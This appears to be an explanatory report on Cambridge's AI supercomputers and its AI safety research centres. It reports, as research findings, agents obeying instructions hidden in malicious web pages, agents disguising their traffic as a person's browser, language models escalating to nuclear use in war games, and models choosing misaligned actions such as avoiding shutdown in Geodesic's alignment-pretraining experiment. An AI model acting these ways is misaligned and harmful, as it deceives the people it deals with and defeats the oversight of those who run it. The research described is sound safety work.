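A separate study for BIST by the consultancy Technopolis estimated that the whole country uses 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, that this will rise to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national facilities meet about 15% of today's demand. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because Dawn, Zenith and Isambard-AI together could supply only about 62 million GPU-hours a year, or 0.2% of the lower estimate of current use. The 15% may be a share of users instead of hours, but the forecast needs a better explanation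 before anyone uses it to plan a new machine.

Cambridge's own record is mostly individual examples. The government said in January 2026 that Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, including work on personalised cancer vaccines. Researchers there were using AI to find the parts of a tumour the immune system should attack. This could speed up vaccine design, but the government did not report any resulting vaccine or trial.

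IceNet forecasts Arctic sea ice by learning from past patterns of ice and weather. It can forecast months ahead more accurately than older systems, which calculate the physics directly. Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, said at Zenith's launch that retraining IceNet on the new machine had made it even more accurate, but the University of Cambridge did not say by how much. Ships use such forecasts to avoid ice, and biologists use them to follow migrating animals. Another group plans to use Zenith to train cancer models for the National Health Service, according to Scientific Computing World.

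It is unclear whether anyone has used the Cambridge machines for AI safety research. "Safer AI" was one of AIRR's official aims, according to the evaluation's contract notice in BidStats' *PS24280*, and in 2023 ministers promised the government's own AI safety team priority access to the new computers. But the projects that the government and the University have publicised for Dawn and Zenith concern health, the environment and energy. Neither has published a full list, so there may be safety projects too. A Gateway award would be large enough for many experiments on open models. Some of Cambridge's safety researchers don't need GPUs, including those who study how governments could regulate AI by controlling access to computing power.

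### Power and cooling

The computing service is based mainly at the West Cambridge Data Centre, which it shares with the University's administrative systems and its publishing and exams business. The building has not always met the needs of the machines inside it. In March 2025 it briefly lost all power during work on the electrical system, and Dawn took longer to return than most other services. From April the research computing hall had to run on a reduced supply of 1 megawatt.

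On 7 August 2025, one of the chillers that cool the water carrying heat away from the servers failed. Without chillers, the hall would soon overheat. Staff stopped all jobs overnight, suspended the service again for the weekend and then reopened it for short jobs only. They closed the incident on 21 August. Dawn and the rest of the service were off again for three days in September while engineers worked on the building.

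The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* gives the hall's capacity as 1.3 megawatts in March 2026, with an increase to 1.8 planned for April. At their manufacturers' maximum ratings, Zenith's GPUs would draw about 0.8 megawatts and Dawn's about 0.6. If both machines are in the hall, as seems likely, their GPUs alone could have exceeded its March capacity.

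The last large job is to connect the old and new electrical systems so that each can take over if the other fails. The University first planned this for April 2026 and then provisionally moved it to 8–15 December. The work could shut the hall for up to eight days, plus the time needed to turn everything off and on again. Zenith's users would be affected even if their GPUs were in another building, because their data is stored in this hall.

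Cambridge's supercomputers are small by commercial standards. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a British start-up's plan for a data centre that would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 90. The data centre may not get enough electricity until the 2030s. The Cambridge hall can run on the University's existing supply, but a site like that would depend on the regional grid.

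### Sunrise, the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab and American chips

The University has also developed a supercomputer called Sunrise with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that researches nuclear fusion. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas, or plasma. Experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers want to use Sunrise to predict how the plasma will behave and test designs before building them. According to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*, the machine draws 1.4 megawatts and only fusion researchers may use it. Its backers aimed to start it in June 2026.

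The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, announced at Zenith's launch, is a partnership between the University, AMD and Dell. The University's computing service will host it, and hospitals, public bodies and companies will be able to try out AI systems there before using them on real work. *AMD, Dell and University of Cambridge set SAIL on AI lab* (Baldock, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which describes plans but no results. According to the announcement, the systems will be "open and interoperable", leaving users free to change supplier, but the lab will build them on AMD's chips and software. AMD has an interest in this because most AI developers still use Nvidia's.

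"Sovereign" here cannot mean that the technology is British, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Dell are all American companies. The government argues that using several types of chip makes the country's computing more resilient. That would help if one company ran short or raised its prices, but not if the United States restricted exports by all of them.

Owning the machines still gives the UK some control. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and people who reached them over the internet lost access. A supercomputer in Cambridge would keep working under a similar order. British officials decide who uses it, and sensitive data can stay in the country. An American ban on new chips and spare parts would harm it more gradually, as broken parts could not be replaced and the machine fell behind newer ones.

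The government is also trying to create British suppliers of AI hardware. In December 2026 it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and plans to put their systems into AIRR, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). If this succeeds, the country would depend less on American designs but would still need foreign factories. Olson points out that even Nvidia has its chips made by a Taiwanese company, which relies on Dutch equipment.

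## What do Cambridge's AI safety researchers study, and what have they found?

Cambridge's AI safety researchers work in two university centres and a few small independent groups. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats, including AI, that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies only AI, and its topics range from automated warfare to AI's effects on democracy.

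### CSER and CFI

The philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype. Its researchers study AI as well as pandemics, nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and extreme climate change. Human extinction has no past examples to study, so they rely heavily on scenarios and comparisons with smaller disasters.

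CFI grew out of a proposal written partly at CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million over ten years, and the centre opened in 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described its remit as broader than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk. Some of its work concerns ordinary uses of AI. One project studied tools meant to explain a model's decisions and found that engineers mostly use them to fix their own models. The people affected by the decisions rarely see the explanations, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*.

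CSER and CFI have been part of the University's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear security, became CSER's director in March 2025 (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*). Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is CFI's executive director, and Stephen Cave is its academic director. The Institute's announcement of Adams's appointment, *Dr Rachel Adams*, is undated.

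CFI's original grant was due to run out in about 2026, and it is unclear what will replace it. University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites donors and companies to support the centre but doesn't name a replacement for the Leverhulme money. CFI has other income, including project grants and fees from its master's courses. University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* lists two grants at CSER, on disease outbreaks and lethal humidity, and none at CFI. The list is only a sample, so CFI may well have grants that it omits.

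CSER relies partly on donors who worry about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity that Tallinn co-founded, gave it $1 million, which made it possible to fund a director for five years, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). The historian Matthew Connelly took that post in July 2023, less than two years before Amadae became director.

### What companies disclose about AI agents

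AI agents act for their users, for example by buying a ticket or editing files, instead of only answering questions. Leon Staufer, a master's student at CFI, led a survey of what companies publish about the safety of their agents.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be available to the public, able to handle many kinds of task, and either widely used or made by a major company. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as which model it runs on and whether the user can stop it. They relied on public documents and letters from the companies, and did not test the agents.

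Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies often pointed to documents about the underlying model. But a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has a password and a bank card, and it can follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page. Security researchers found flaws of this kind in Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025.

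The Index also covers how agents behave towards other people and websites. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six used settings that made their traffic look as if it came from an ordinary person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from.

A company with an empty entry may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues accept that the others may have unpublished ones. They gave all the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The Index therefore measures openness more than safety. It also describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and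 companies update them often.

### Controlling AI through computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, but the first two are easy to copy and hide. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that computing power gives governments a better way to control AI. Belfield worked at Cambridge, and CSaP's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists him as a project manager at the centre. Several of his co-authors worked at OpenAI.

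Their argument rests on chips being physical objects. A large training run needs so many chips, and so much electricity, that it is hard to conceal. Officials can count chips and stop someone from buying them, which they cannot do with an algorithm that is already public. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The largest AI models were also using about 350 million times as much computing power as thirteen years earlier, so developers could not easily do without it.

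The paper suggested an international register of AI chips and limits on how many chips could be linked together. It also raised the idea of requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, much as nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised use. It acknowledged serious drawbacks: a register could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in governments, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

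The problem that better algorithms pose for compute thresholds soon became visible. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which came close to the leading American models of the time on many tests but took roughly a third of that number of calculations to train. In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same threshold in a 2025 law to define which models the law covers.

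### The AI race and nuclear weapons

Some Cambridge research is about how people talk about AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of CSER, distinguishes three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because it makes caution look like losing. A real race can push developers to skip safety work, and the winner might gain a dangerous amount of power.

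Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then American politicians and company leaders often described a race with China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that there was little evidence that China's government was pursuing that goal, and that belief in a race could start one, since each side has a reason to hurry if it thinks the other is hurrying. He relied on public statements and policies, so his argument can't rule out a secret programme. The fear of a race also has some basis, because the Chinese company DeepSeek openly aims to build AI as capable as humans, whatever its government wants.

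In 2026 CSER launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which Amadae developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she warned that leaders with about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision might defer to an AI system, and that some systems tend to favour rapid escalation. An experiment from outside Cambridge gives this some support. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries in a war game. All five escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But those models are now old, and a game is weak evidence about what a model would advise in a real crisis.

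### The independent groups

Meridian, a non-profit company in Cambridge, houses several of the groups outside the University. It offers desks and some research support for three to twelve months, according to the listing *Visiting Researcher*. It also houses the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals that runs workshops for people who want to work on AI safety. In April 2025 Meridian and the Hub ran a week-long programme to help people who had already taken a training course turn their ideas into funding proposals.

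The ERA fellowship pays people to spend ten weeks in Cambridge researching the technical safety or governance of AI. Fellows get a mentor, and ERA covers their travel and lodging. The summer 2026 round ran from July to September, and the next begins in January 2027. The best fellows can stay on in funded posts for six months or more, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. CFI is one of its partners.

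The effect of such programmes is hard to measure, because they choose people who are already keen and might have found safety work anyway. Geodesic Research is the best local example of the programmes working. Puria Radmard, a Cambridge doctoral student in neuroscience, and Cameron Tice, who had just finished a Cambridge master's degree, founded it under Meridian in July 2025. Kyle O'Brien, who led its first major project, arrived through ERA. Another recruit met Radmard at a talk the Hub organised.

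### Geodesic's experiment

Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text is about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how models might deceive people. Geodesic wanted to know whether a model learns from such text how an AI is expected to behave, in which case writing about dangerous AI could help make models dangerous.

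In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and the AIs in them behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

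The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted, for example by avoiding shutdown. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the lesson carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, new questions |
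|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% are close to chance. The drops to 9% and 6% are much too large to be due to chance. Adding good examples also worked better than removing the bad ones, perhaps because a model trained without any examples of such decisions has nothing to base its choice on.

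Companies train their models further before release, to make them helpful and stop them from assisting with dangerous requests. Geodesic did a simple version of this and then instructed the models to behave well. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, although bad examples might be expected to make a model worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour a model has already seen a lot of may be easier to remove in later training.

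The good examples still worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. The finished model then made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. A company could therefore try the method on a model it already has. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points.

These models were tiny by commercial standards, and picking one of two written answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The team could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. They also left out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Geodesic Research now thinks this may be the most important source of misalignment, and notes that replications of its experiment have already run into the problem. It is now testing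 whether the effects of good early training survive reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 120 billion parameters.

Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, twice the largest Gateway award from the AI Research Resource. Geodesic ran its experiment on Isambard-AI in Bristol, not on Cambridge's own supercomputers.

### Does extinction risk distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers replied that such warnings about imagined future machines draw attention away from harm companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. This is a reasonable worry about any centre that studies human extinction, because money and ministers' time are limited.

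Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term ones should work together, because the two sets of problems overlap. For example, a model whose decisions nobody can explain is a problem for someone refused a loan today, and would be a bigger problem if it ran a power grid.

Some direct evidence also comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), political scientists in Zurich, who ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and the critics are at least as concerned about research grants and laws. In Cambridge, the people who worried about extinction helped set up a second centre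 with a broader remit, so there is little sign there that work on extinction has crowded out work on present harms.

### Do donors shape the agenda?

Some of the field's main donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, is the main backer of Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave the Cambridge AI Safety Hub £164,884, according to the funder's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs*, and has promised Geodesic a grant.

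The best-known criticism of the field came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp of CSER, who published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that a small group of similar people had built the study of existential risk around their own values, especially the belief that humanity should use technology to reach a vast and flourishing future. Most people have never agreed to that goal, yet it affects which risks researchers take seriously and which remedies they consider. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from this goal and to give the public more say. Cremer also wrote that senior colleagues had privately warned them that people could lose their funding for criticising leading figures.

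Defenders replied that the paper lumped together people with very different views, and that nobody needs an unusual philosophy to want to avoid extinction. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman developed the second point in detail in 2023, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments use for road safety, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument addresses the criticism about values better than the criticism about money. Cremer's account of private warnings is hard to check, but if people did keep quiet for fear of losing grants, there would be little public evidence of it.

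Tallinn's investments could bias research in more than one direction. As an investor in Anthropic, he gains if the company grows, but he also signed the letter calling for a pause. Funders' influence on which questions researchers study is probably a bigger issue than their influence on the answers. Geodesic says it has no commercial stake in any method, and there is no reason to doubt it. But it wants to hand its methods to the leading companies, and when it announced its plans, its advisers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who think those companies should stop building more powerful models would want research on how to stop them. CFI has had less of this problem so far, because the Leverhulme Trust's money comes from a soap fortune. That could change if CFI replaces the grant with money from AI companies.

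### Has the research changed anything?

CSER has advised the UN Secretary-General, the World Health Organization and the British, American and EU authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that CFI members were at an EU scientific panel. Neither source includes an example of a decision that changed as a result.

The 2024 paper on computing power discussed the kind of threshold used in the American and European rules. But Biden's order came out four months before the paper, and EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold by December 2023. Some of the paper's authors had been writing about computing power for years, so their earlier work may have influenced the rules.

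Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student in AI, had a clearer influence by moving into government. He advised the science secretary in 2023 and helped to set up the government's AI Safety Institute and AI Research Resource. He came from the computer science department, not from CSER or CFI.

There is weaker evidence that companies have changed what they do. Geodesic Research claims that leading companies now use its techniques, and gives Anthropic as an example. Anthropic's researchers did report something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), where stories about AIs behaving well improved the behaviour of older Claude models. However, they could have got the idea elsewhere. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind wrote about self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025, and Tice and colleagues say his essay helped inspire their own experiment.
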